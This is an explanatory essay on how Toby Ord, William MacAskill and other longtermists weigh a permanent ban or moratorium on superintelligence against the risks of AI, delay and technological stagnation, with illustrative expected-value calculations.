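# How Toby Ord, William MacAskill and other longtermists judge giving up advanced AI

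## What it means to lose humanity's potential

Longtermism is the view that one of the most important moral tasks people face today is to make the distant future go better. Many longtermists give top priority to preventing existential catastrophes, which include both human extinction and events that humanity survives but that permanently prevent it from achieving most of what it could have. This broad definition complicates their judgement of proposals to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban would remove the danger that superintelligence destroys humanity, but superintelligence might also be the only way to achieve most of the good that a long future could hold. If so, giving it up permanently could count as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity then survived for millions of years.

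Toby Ord and William MacAskill are the two philosophers whose views on this most influence longtermists. Both made their careers at Oxford and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Many of the movement's debates take place on a website, the EA Forum. Ord worked on global poverty before he turned, "only reluctantly" by his own account, to the risks facing humanity's future. MacAskill warns about a long stagnation of technology in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

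### Ord's definition and its three forms

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Potential here means the set of futures still open to humanity, valued by how good the best reachable ones are. Convergence Analysis's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Ord chose not to give a formula for turning the set of futures into a value. Ord also uses "humanity" loosely, to leave room for animals and for successors to *Homo sapiens*, so the potential at stake may include non-human lives.

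*The Precipice* describes losing humanity's potential as getting "locked into a bad set of futures", and Ord sorts such catastrophes by what they lock in. Extinction locks in a world without humans, an unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia locks in a civilisation in a terrible form "with little or no value". In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord (2019) told an effective altruism conference that in all three cases a vast range of possible futures shrinks irreversibly to a narrow range of poor ones.

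Ord sets a high threshold for existential catastrophe. He excludes even a terrible new dark age if humanity could recover from it. After an existential catastrophe, some minor kinds of flourishing and a remote chance of recovery may remain, but "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis proposes a separate category for events that permanently destroy some of humanity's potential, but not the vast majority of it. A ban on superintelligence could belong in that category, as a grave and lasting loss but not an existential catastrophe.

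### Bostrom's definition and technological maturity

Ord was refining an older idea. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His later and better-known definition has two branches: the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom then divided the possibilities into four classes, which Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, set out in the course of criticising them:

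- Extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or levels off.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irredeemably bad.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity and then wrecks its prospects.

All four classes depend on technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having nearly all the technological capabilities anyone could ever attain. He measures it by economic productivity and control over nature.

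It takes little argument to classify a permanent ban on superintelligence as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's scheme. A civilisation that forbids machines cleverer than people gives up one of the most powerful capabilities there could be, and probably many others that only such machines would invent, so its development levels off. A defender of the ban could still object that human researchers might get close to technological maturity unaided, given a few million years. That is an uncertain empirical claim about how far unassisted minds can go, and the defender has little else to dispute within the scheme.

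Ord's classification of existential catastrophes has no category for stagnation. A world under a ban still has people, cities and universities, so it is neither extinction nor collapse. To count as an existential catastrophe, it must be an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord divides dystopias by who wants them. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, most people want a desired dystopia, only some want an enforced one, and nobody wants an undesired one, which persists because people cannot coordinate to leave it. A world with a popular ban would have to be a desired dystopia, and one where a powerful few policed an unpopular ban would be an enforced dystopia. In either case, someone has to show that the world holds little of the value that was available, even though it might seem pleasant to the people living in it. The same entry shows how much this judgment depends on moral theory, using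 the example of a world where everyone forever enjoys the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who compares that world with one optimised for positive experience, may have to call it a dystopia, though many other people would call it a triumph.

Ord partly makes this argument himself. In a passage that Convergence Analysis reproduces, he writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, merely locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once, but the decision may already have fixed a terrible outcome. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he also said that institutions built on the principle of never failing might overreach,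 and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way without anyone noticing.

These passages show that Ord always saw a downside to caution. They do not settle whether giving up advanced AI would forfeit humanity's potential, because his example is giving up all further technology. Under a ban on superintelligence, medicine, energy, spaceflight and weaker kinds of AI could still improve. Whether the ban would lock in anything like "the current state" depends on how much of the future's value requires superintelligence.

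### Potential as expected value

Five years before *The Precipice*, Ord helped propose a different definition. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015) considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, leaving only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out exactly the kind of event that people should work to prevent. If it is one, and humanity then escapes, a supposedly permanent loss was not permanent. The paper concludes that potential is a matter of degree, and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, and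 losing the remaining hope of escape would be a second one.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives this idea a more exact form. Leaving aside her refinements about which probabilities to use, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. Greaves mentions 90 per cent as a possible value for α and thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. In words, the event must do a large part of the damage that extinction would do.

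When applied to a ban, the formula includes the chance that someone will repeal the ban and the chance that superintelligence would have gone badly, both of which Bostrom's classes leave out. An example with invented numbers shows how much these chances matter. In it, a future in which superintelligence goes well is worth 100, a future in which it kills everyone is worth 0, and a long future without it is worth 10. The example assumes that a later generation that repeals the ban faces the same odds as the present one, and it ignores all other dangers.

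| Chance that superintelligence goes well | Chance of repeal | Expected value without a ban | Expected value with a ban | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 13.5 | 83% |
| 80% | 50% | 80 | 45 | 44% |
| 20% | 5% | 20 | 10.5 | 48% |

Only the ban in the top row counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold, and none of the bans does at 90 per cent. If the future without superintelligence is worth 30 instead of 10, the ban in the bottom row becomes a gain, yielding 29.5 compared with 20. So two people who agree about what the best future looks like, and about how much worse the future under a ban would be, could still disagree about whether the ban is a catastrophe because they give different odds of surviving AI.

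The expected-value definition also changes the baseline for measuring a loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom compares humanity's actual course with the best one it could reach, which makes failing to get something wonderful a catastrophe in itself. They would rather call that failure a missed "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. Greaves makes the same distinction about space settlement. Never settling another planet is not an event, so one may decline to call it a catastrophe, but an event that made settlement much less likely could well be one. By that standard, trying and failing to build superintelligence would only be a missed opportunity, while outlawing it would be an event that could be judged as a possible catastrophe.

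### Two tests for a ban

The definitions differ, but they all require anyone who says that a ban on superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe to show roughly the same two things. The first is that the ban would be permanent, meaning that humanity could not undo it or would be very unlikely to. The second is that the ban would remove most of the value that humanity could otherwise have reached.

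It is hard to say what would make a ban on advanced AI permanent, since people can always repeal a law. Greaves considers the suggestion that potential is the value of the best future that remains possible at all, in which case a ban would leave potential untouched for as long as repeal was conceivable. She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. A ban would again leave potential untouched, because if lifting it were the best policy, a humanity following that policy would lift it. She rejects both proposals because they would equally excuse a global dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow, which everyone in this debate wants to count as a loss of potential. A ban's effect on potential depends instead on how likely repeal is, and that depends on treaties, police powers and what later generations will have learned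 to want.

Writing about climate change, Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the visible damage comes centuries later. A ban that begins as an ordinary, repealable law would therefore become a catastrophe, if it ever did, at the moment it could no longer be reversed, and perhaps nobody would notice. A ban that ended after a thousand years would not count as an existential catastrophe because it would not be permanent, and Ord thinks delays of that kind lose very little.

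The size test depends on comparing the best future with superintelligence to the best one without it. No one can make this comparison with much confidence, and it leaves the most room for moral assumptions.

### Whose values?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp think those assumptions are built into the definition. They argue that the standard account of existential risk rests on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of being), total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the total amount of well-being) and a strong form of longtermism. In an example that resembles a ban on advanced AI, humanity lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but makes no major technological progress. Bostrom's original definition puts this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year,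 and they doubt that many people would equate the two. Few philosophers hold theories that would commit them to doing so. In a survey Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 per cent identified as consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians. They would prefer researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are good.

*The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical essay on MacAskill in The New Republic, argues more bluntly that longtermists must rate a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise on Earth as a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. "On a par" is an overstatement, because a definition with a threshold can put two events in the same category without making them equally bad. The ban in the top row of the table loses 83 per cent of expected value, while extinction loses all of it. But this correction does not help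 longtermists much, because a nuclear war from which civilisation recovered would not be an existential catastrophe. A longtermist might therefore have to judge the peaceful billion years worse than that war.

Ord argues that the importance of protecting humanity's potential does not depend on utilitarianism. He offers five moral foundations for it: the harm to people alive at the time, the loss of everything the future could have held, the betrayal of past generations who handed their work down, the lack of prudence and wisdom that a reckless humanity would show, and the possibility that humans are the only beings in the universe able to understand it. He does not say what a good future consists of. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then work that out at length, in what he calls the long reflection.

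Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons show why many moral theories would care about extinction, but not that those theories share the rest of the longtermist programme. This seems right for a permanent ban on superintelligence. In a peaceful world, the ban would cause no sudden harm to people alive today, though they may miss cures that superintelligence would have brought. That world would keep its cathedrals, its poems and the continuity between generations, and it would still have minds that can study the universe. Caution about a dangerous technology also looks prudent. Of the five foundations, only the loss of future value is a clear reason to reject the ban, and only if that value is enormous and out of reach by other means. Ord draws on a broad range of moral views to oppose extinction, but most of them give little reason to oppose the ban.

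Ord's refusal to say which future is best helps him more, because it answers the charge that he has written a posthuman utopia into the definition. It also means he cannot assume that the best future needs superintelligence, but those who would ban it permanently cannot assume that it doesn't. A ban that no later generation could lift would bind them all to a guess made before humanity had reflected on which future is best.

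## Ord: delay is cheap, permanence is not

Ord's own plan puts off that guess for as long as possible. In *The Precipice* he proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next, and humanity starts fulfilling its potential only after that.

### Security before reflection

Getting through this century would not be enough for existential security, because even a small risk adds up if it never shrinks. Ord shows this with an example that *What is existential security*, an EA Forum post on the idea, reproduces. If humanity cut existential risk to 1 per cent per century and held it there, it would last only another 100 centuries on average. If it went on to cut the risk by a tenth in each later century, its chance of surviving all the centuries to come would be

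(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

Ord therefore wants humanity to set a risk budget for its entire future and divide it among the generations. He thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because institutions and habits of prudence built now would protect later centuries too, and technology may reach a ceiling after which no new dangers appear. He also says humanity could either manage a new risk from the start or avoid it by "sidestepping" it. Declining to build a dangerous machine sidesteps the risk, so from the beginning his strategy allowed for a halt to AI.

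The long reflection would be a large intellectual project. Ord told his conference audience in 2019 that moral philosophers have mostly studied wrong actions and bad outcomes, and know much less about what would be best. People would need mature theories for comparing what their descendants might accomplish, as well as science, engineering, economics and political theory to tell which futures are feasible. Ord sets no deadline for this work and says humanity will have as much time as it needs once it is secure.

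### What a delay costs

That patience makes sense only if little is lost by waiting. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that delaying intergalactic travel loses only "about one part in five billion" of the reachable universe each year, as cosmic expansion carries galaxies beyond the range of any ship that could ever leave Earth. A delay of 1,000 years would therefore lose one part in five million, or 0.00002 per cent. A halt of that length would make up for the loss if it lowered existential risk by one chance in five million.

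By the same reasoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years (0.01 × 5 billion). This slightly understates the acceptable delay, because waiting loses nothing in the futures where humanity has already destroyed itself. If humanity's chance of survival is five in six, roughly Ord's estimate for the coming century, the break-even delay rises to about 59 million years.

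Bostrom had made the same kind of argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that every second of delay in settling space forgoes an enormous number of possible lives, but concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His figure implies a yearly loss of at most one part in a billion, up to five times Ord's. The difference hardly matters for a halt to AI, since even at one part in a billion, the loss over a thousand years would be only 0.0001 per cent.

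Both figures cover only lost resources and leave out the dangers of waiting, which could be far larger. Ord puts the risk from nature, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. Over 1,000 years that could come to 0.1 per cent, or 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies, and he thinks the risks that humans create are much greater. A civilisation that has already reached existential security therefore loses little by waiting, but for any other the loss depends mostly on how dangerous the wait is.

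Who benefits also makes almost no difference to the calculation. Bostrom noted that people who care only about those who will exist anyway have more reason to hurry, because faster progress might let people now alive live much longer. Nearly everyone alive today would die during a delay of a century, even though such a delay is trivial on a cosmic scale.

### Ord on slowing technology, 2020 to 2026

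Although Ord thought humanity would lose little by delay, he did not at first campaign for it. In April 2020, discussing *The Precipice* on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, he said that slowing technological progress would be extremely difficult and that he did not recommend trying. A unified humanity could develop its powers more carefully, he argued, but if one country held back, others might run ahead and create similar risk. He also thought that the few people who cared about the long-term future would waste their energy by arguing against progress, and would probably alienate those they hoped to persuade. He wanted them to work instead on making humanity wiser, including through international institutions that could overcome such failures of cooperation.

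This objection was that slowing all technology is impractical. Halting one kind of AI is a narrower aim, and events made it more urgent. In June 2025, Ord told 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation that gives career advice, that he was very concerned developers would cut corners to win a race that trillion-dollar companies had joined. He was not sure whether to raise or lower his 2020 estimate of the existential risk from AI, about 1 in 10 over the century. He thought it lucky that language models had learned a great deal about human values from text. He was also thinking about how scientists had halted research in other fields, and discussed the lessons for AI in Forethought's *Inference scaling, AI agents, and moratoria*.

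Ord argued for a moratorium on superintelligence in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 2 July 2026. About 15 years earlier, he had wondered whether there should be a moratorium on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, but it was hard to interest anyone in banning something that nobody could do yet.

Ord has also become more hopeful about cooperation, and now thinks that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence because each would be protecting its own people. He compares the danger to COVID, which he recognized from early data only about two weeks before the threat was obvious to everyone. As a precedent for checking compliance, he cites the Cold War powers, which proved they had destroyed nuclear bombers by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see them.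 The United States and China might similarly each bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test one another's, and then destroy them or hand them to an international body.

A treaty like this would be the sort of institution Ord called for in 2020, so the two interviews conflict less than they seem to. But the COVID comparison depends on AI improving gradually enough for governments to see the danger coming, and Ord concedes that recursive self-improvement might take AI from impressive to all-powerful before anyone noticed.

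### A moratorium instead of a pause

Ord dislikes the word "pause" because it suggests that people want superintelligence, only a little later. He suspects they don't, "at least not for the foreseeable future". He compares a moratorium to a parent's decision not to go skydiving. The parent has not sworn never to go, and might reconsider if their child produced a lot of evidence that it was all right. Development resumes automatically when a pause runs out, but a moratorium continues until people decide to lift it.

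Ord signed the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He took that to mean a pause lasting until humanity was making an effort in proportion to the stakes. He says the companies' alignment teams, which try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had something like ten people each at the time.

Ord admits he does not know where to draw the line. For recursive self-improvement, he mentions a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how much they may increase each year, and a cap on the computing power that companies may use to automate their own research. The exact number could be somewhat arbitrary as long as everyone agreed on it and inspectors could check it. He favours limits on computing power because they are easier to write into law than a ban on anything that counts as self-improvement. If the rule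 had to be vague, a panel of five judges could decide by majority whether a company had broken it. He wants people to agree first not to build superintelligence, and then to work out how far towards it they can safely go.

These options affect humanity's potential very differently. A speed limit only postpones superintelligence, unless someone sets it at zero and makes it a permanent ban. A capability ceiling could last forever. A fixed cap on computing power falls in between, since better algorithms would let developers achieve more under the same cap.

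Ord would make lifting the moratorium depend on safety and legitimacy. On safety, he points to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal that developers meet the normal standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers, without having to prove that nothing could go wrong. Ord would not insist on a complete list of safety requirements in advance, because people may not yet know what belongs on it. On legitimacy, he wants a debate that reaches far beyond Silicon Valley and the West, and he would like at least half the people on Earth to think superintelligence is a good idea before anyone builds it. Otherwise, a few companies might subject all future generations to superintelligent rulers against the will of almost everyone.

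Ord supposes, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is only 1 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, that means 80 million expected deaths, which he says is more than the Second World War caused, even without counting future generations. The argument doesn't depend on longtermism, so it could persuade many people who care little about the far future. But it leaves out the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. About 60 million people die every year, and someone confident that superintelligence would soon prevent most of those deaths could use the same arithmetic to argue for haste. Ord's stronger point is that gambling with people's lives without their consent is different from failing to rescue them with an unproven technology.

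### How a moratorium might end, or fail to

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, worried that a moratorium could backfire. If governments imposed it too early, the public might see it as an overreaction and resist a second one when the danger was greater. Factories would keep making chips during the moratorium, so developers could leap ahead as soon as it ended. Companies that had been behind would also have caught up to the permitted limit, so more of them would be ready to race.

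Ord accepts that all this could happen. To limit the stockpile of chips, he suggests restricting ASML, which makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories need. It is possibly the only company whose compliance would be required. The restriction would stop factories from expanding their output, but they would still add to the stockpile every year. Ord is more optimistic about the backlash, and thinks a moratorium would more likely get easier to keep the longer it lasted. Investors who had bet on superintelligence would write off their losses, others would not follow them, and people would get used to living without it.

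He also puts great weight on moral norms, which he thinks people in AI underrate. Many intellectuals between 1880 and 1920 assumed that once people could alter the genetic makeup of future generations, everyone would do it. Ord says they would be bewildered to learn that scientists gained that ability and then left it alone, and that nobody is cloning humans either. He thinks no worldwide system of laboratory inspections was needed because people "stopped wanting to do it". He sees a similar norm beginning to form among AI companies against training models to reason in ways humans cannot read.

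The comparison with cloning is encouraging but imperfect. Many countries outlaw human cloning, so law as well as morality has restrained it, and nobody expects cloning to earn anything like the profits that AI companies hope for. The norm against genetically altering future generations has also been broken at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the norm survived. There might be no chance to restore a norm against superintelligence after a violation, because a single violation could be the catastrophe the norm was meant to prevent.

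### Time for the long reflection

A moratorium would also affect an objection to Ord's strategy. In *AMA Toby Ord, author of The Precipice*, a 2020 question thread on the EA Forum, one participant argued that a long reflection makes sense only if nobody builds an aligned AGI, meaning an AI with general abilities like a human's that pursues the goals people intend. Such an AI could do much of the reflecting or speed it up, so the reflection would not be long. People would therefore have to finish most of their thinking about values before they built it.

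Ord answered questions from the thread on video. His later proposal removes much of the conflict, whether or not he had this objection in mind. Under a moratorium, people could reflect before anyone built superintelligence, as the objector thought they must. The objection also assumes that faster reasoning would settle the matter, but people would still need time to debate the conclusions and decide whether to accept them. Developers would also have already chosen the values of the machine advising them.

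Another participant in the same thread said that humanity might adopt such extreme norms of caution to reach existential security that it stifled free thought and never held a genuine long reflection. A moratorium makes this problem worse. Ord hopes people will come to regard the makers of unreadable AI as villains. If they regarded the creators of superintelligence the same way, it would be harder to win the majority he requires for lifting the moratorium, and a later generation might keep it without having weighed the evidence.

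Ord has his own reasons to fear that outcome. He has warned about irrevocably giving up technological progress, and he told the Future of Life Institute that humanity's rightful heirs might include artificial intelligences. A moratorium closes off no futures as long as society can lift it, but if society never will, it could close off many, even if the law still allowed repeal.

A rough calculation shows how much more the risk of permanence matters than delay. It uses the invented values from earlier, 100 for a future in which superintelligence goes well and 10 for a long future without it, and Ord's figure of a 1 in 10 chance that AI destroys humanity's potential. It also assumes that a moratorium would eliminate that risk but has a probability q of never ending. Going ahead now has an expected value of 90. The moratorium has an expected value of 100(1 − q) + 10q, so it is the worse choice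 if q exceeds about 11 per cent. If the moratorium only halved the risk, the limit would be about 6 per cent. Someone who put the risk at 50 per cent and expected the moratorium to eliminate it could accept a q of up to 56 per cent. Including the galaxies lost in a thousand years of delay would not visibly change these limits.

Ord's book and his interview are therefore consistent if the moratorium stays open to revision, which depends on the kind of norm that supports it. Medical researchers condemn experiments on people who have not consented, but still run trials on volunteers. A norm against building superintelligence without good evidence of safety and broad public consent would similarly set conditions that later generations would have to meet before going ahead. The norm against human cloning is closer to plain revulsion, and there is little public discussion of what evidence would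 justify lifting it.

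## MacAskill: the danger of standing still

Under a permanent moratorium on superintelligence, humanity would have to survive its other dangers indefinitely. MacAskill explains why a long wait could be fatal in his chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future*. Stagnation is a long period in which technological progress and economic growth nearly stop. Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. MacAskill worries that even temporary stagnation could end in extinction or collapse before anyone restarted progress. He is writing about a slowdown that nobody chose, so applying his argument to a ban on AI takes a further step.

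### Why progress might stop

MacAskill writes in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* that science in the Islamic world, which had flourished in Baghdad, slowed markedly at some point between 1200 and 1400, though he adds that historians dispute when and by how much. The world as a whole did not stagnate because other regions kept progressing, but a slowdown today might leave no region that does.

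MacAskill expects a period of stagnation partly because ideas are getting harder to find. Earlier discoveries help later researchers, but researchers also make the easy discoveries first, and he thinks the second effect is stronger. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion and needed thousands of people. MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity growth has not sped up and may have slowed slightly.

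Until now, the world has made up for harder problems by adding researchers. Falling birth rates threaten that supply. The economic theory MacAskill relies on, known as semi-endogenous growth, makes the connection exact. In its simplest form, the long-run growth rate of technology is

g = n / β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A larger share of the population can go into research for a while, but not forever. Once the number of researchers stops growing, n is zero and g eventually falls to zero too. Better scientific institutions would not change this. They would raise the level of technology, MacAskill notes, but would be very unlikely to raise its growth rate permanently.

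AI could stop research from depending on the birth rate. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that limited human research labour holds progress to its present pace, and that if AI did the research, thousands of years of advances might arrive within a lifetime. He saw the century as a race between automated research and a shrinking supply of human researchers. He put the chance of stagnation by 2100 at 35 per cent, ahead of faster growth (30 per cent), growth at the usual rate (25 per cent) and a catastrophe that kills billions (10 per cent). He warned that he would probably disagree with several of these numbers by the time the book came out.

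### How long it might last, and why that matters

A stagnation would end if even one country restarted growth. MacAskill doubts that this guarantees a short stagnation, because the world increasingly shares one culture, which might turn against science, especially under a world government. A smaller population would also make it harder for an unusual society to restart progress alone, and repeated disasters might undo each attempt. He points out that if stagnation has a 90 per cent chance of lasting only a couple of centuries and a 10 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length is more than a thousand years (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180).

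The danger depends on the level of technology at which progress stops. A world stuck in the 1920s would eventually have run out of fossil fuels with nothing to replace them. If progress stopped a few decades from now, people might know how to make engineered pathogens but not how to defend against them, and they would face that danger again every century. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar case in *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress, rejecting the idea that ending growth is the safe choice.

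A ban on superintelligence would not by itself produce such a world, because other research would continue. But if MacAskill is right about ideas and birth rates, AI is the most promising way to keep progress going, and a strict enough ban would remove it. The ban might then lead to general stagnation over a century or two. Much depends on the ban's scope, since a rule that allowed narrow AI systems to design vaccines and run experiments would preserve more of AI's contribution to progress than one that stopped AI research altogether.

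People could also end a ban more easily than a stagnation, at least at first. They would still know how to build advanced AI, whereas a stagnating society could not quickly replace its missing generations of researchers. But MacAskill thinks societies tend to be malleable early on and rigid later, a claim that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats as contentious. If this is true of bans, one adopted while AI is new could be much harder to lift a century later.

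### The risk of a thousand-year halt

Ord's estimates from 2020 can illustrate what such a halt might cost, though they are not current forecasts. He put the total existential risk over the coming century at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. Subtracting one from the other leaves about 1 in 15. If a halt removed all the risk from AI and everything else stayed equally dangerous, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be

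(1 − 1/15)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

There is no good reason to expect the other risks to stay the same for a thousand years, however. Much of the remaining 1 in 15 comes from engineered pandemics, which Ord put at 1 in 30, and people can work on those without superintelligence. In the 2022 interview MacAskill was enthusiastic about lamps that sterilise the air with far-ultraviolet light, and about screening wastewater around the world for new pathogens. But Ord also put unforeseen dangers of human making at 1 in 30, and further research could add to those. The result changes a great deal with the direction the risks take:

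| Existential risk from everything except AI | Chance of surviving ten centuries |
|---|---|
| Doubles at once to 2 in 15 per century and stays there | 24% |
| Stays at 1 in 15 per century | 50% |
| Starts at 1 in 15 and falls by a tenth each century | 64% |
| Starts at 1 in 15 and halves each century | 87% |

In the bottom row, the chance of surviving all later centuries as well is still about 87 per cent. If humanity halved its other risks every century during a halt, it would therefore reach something like Ord's existential security without superintelligence.

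The same figures can be used to estimate how long a halt could last before it did more harm than good. Suppose that superintelligence built this century would carry Ord's 1 in 10 risk and, if it went well, would end all other existential risks from the next century on. Suppose also that waiting would make it perfectly safe. Going ahead now would give humanity a 5 in 6 chance of survival. If the other risks stayed at 1 in 15 per century, a halt would improve on that only if it lasted less than about 260 years. If the risk from AI were 50 per cent, the limit would be about 1,200 years. Both limits would be shorter if waiting left some of the AI risk in place, and longer if the other risks fell.

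MacAskill's estimates in 2022 were much lower than Ord's. Excluding AI takeover, he put the chance that civilisation would end this century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. Over ten centuries that comes to 1 to 10 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent chance he gave to misaligned AI taking control this century. His estimates alone therefore do not show whether a thousand-year halt would be more dangerous than going ahead. He could reply that technology will be more dangerous by the time progress stops, and that extinction would leave no civilisation at all, while an AI takeover might replace ours with another of uncertain value.

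### Lifland's objection

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the book in 2022, thought MacAskill had the balance of risks badly wrong. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 5 per cent, as did a group of five forecasters that included him, with individual answers from 1 to 10 per cent. He expected a stagnation to last about 600 years on average. Given how these estimates differed from MacAskill's, he thought MacAskill overrated the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold. Lifland put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover at 35 per cent, while MacAskill put it at 3. He concluded that speeding up AI was bad and that speeding up technology in general was roughly neutral.

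Lifland attributed about half of his scepticism about stagnation to expecting advanced AI sooner than MacAskill did. He gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would transform the economy by 2100, and read MacAskill's figures as implying only about 33 per cent. Lifland's estimate left at most a 20 per cent chance of stagnation. He also suspected that official statistics miss much of the value of the internet, so that research productivity has fallen by less than MacAskill thinks. MacAskill addresses this point in his notes, arguing that older statistics missed just as much, including the benefits of telephones, electric light and running water.

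Lifland was optimistic partly because of AI, and a ban would remove that reason. In a future without transformative AI, he put the chance of stagnation at 25 per cent, while MacAskill's numbers imply about 52 per cent. MacAskill's estimate was therefore about twice Lifland's in the case most like a ban, compared with seven times for stagnation in general. These figures are only a loose guide to a ban, because both men were considering a world where transformative AI had failed to arrive, and a world that had outlawed it might differ in many other ways.

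Lifland was also optimistic because he expected some countries to turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement if growth faltered, since taboo is the main thing holding these technologies back. Ord cites the same taboo as evidence that a norm against superintelligence could last. If Lifland is right that economic pressure would break the taboo, a halt to AI would be less likely to cause permanent stagnation, but the halt would also be less likely to last.

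MacAskill thanked Lifland and praised the review as constructive criticism, but said he was too busy to engage with it fully. His views on timelines later moved much closer to Lifland's.

### From too slow to too fast

By 2025, MacAskill was more worried that progress would be too fast. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by at least a century's worth of technological development in a decade. To illustrate what this might be like, he imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. Governments and other human institutions would have to cope at their usual speed. He thought economic growth of about 10 per cent a year would be good, but he recommended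 slowing the intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in capabilities that could follow once AI automates AI research.

This change weakens MacAskill's original argument for haste. When he thought stagnation was the most likely course for the century, he could argue for faster AI development on the grounds that it would make stagnation less likely. If AI is about to compress a century of progress into a decade, stagnation is unlikely unless people deliberately stop AI or a catastrophe stops it. His old argument still applies to a permanent ban, but it has little force against a slowdown of a few years.

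His Better Futures essays, published in 2025, give a different reason to care how the transition goes. He multiplies humanity's chance of surviving by how good the future would be if it did, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. In a forum comment, posted as wdmacaskill, he put the second number at 10 per cent or less and used an illustrative existential risk of 20 per cent. On those figures, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best one. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. The possible gain from better futures is 36 times as large, but nobody knows how to achieve most of it, and MacAskill concedes that it is unclear how much people can do.

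When MacAskill compared their views in 2022, Ord was far more hopeful. He gave humanity roughly even odds of coming close to the best possible future if it avoided major catastrophe over the next few centuries. This difference affects how much value each should expect a permanent ban to lose. If surviving futures are on average only a tenth as good as the best, a ban that reliably produced a decent world of that average value would lose nothing on average. It could still rule out the best futures, which MacAskill wants people to aim for. A temporary slowdown looks better on MacAskill's view because it might give people time to improve the values and institutions that advanced AI could otherwise lock in.

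### What MacAskill says about a halt

MacAskill does not conclude that AI development should stop now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In the debate that followed, MacAskill put the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent and argued for many partial measures at once. He thinks it will be "extremely valuable" to be able to slow AI down later, and he supports giving governments the means to monitor computing power. But he fears that campaigning for a decades-long ban will make people give up on reducing the risk, and that a badly designed halt could concentrate AI development in too few hands.

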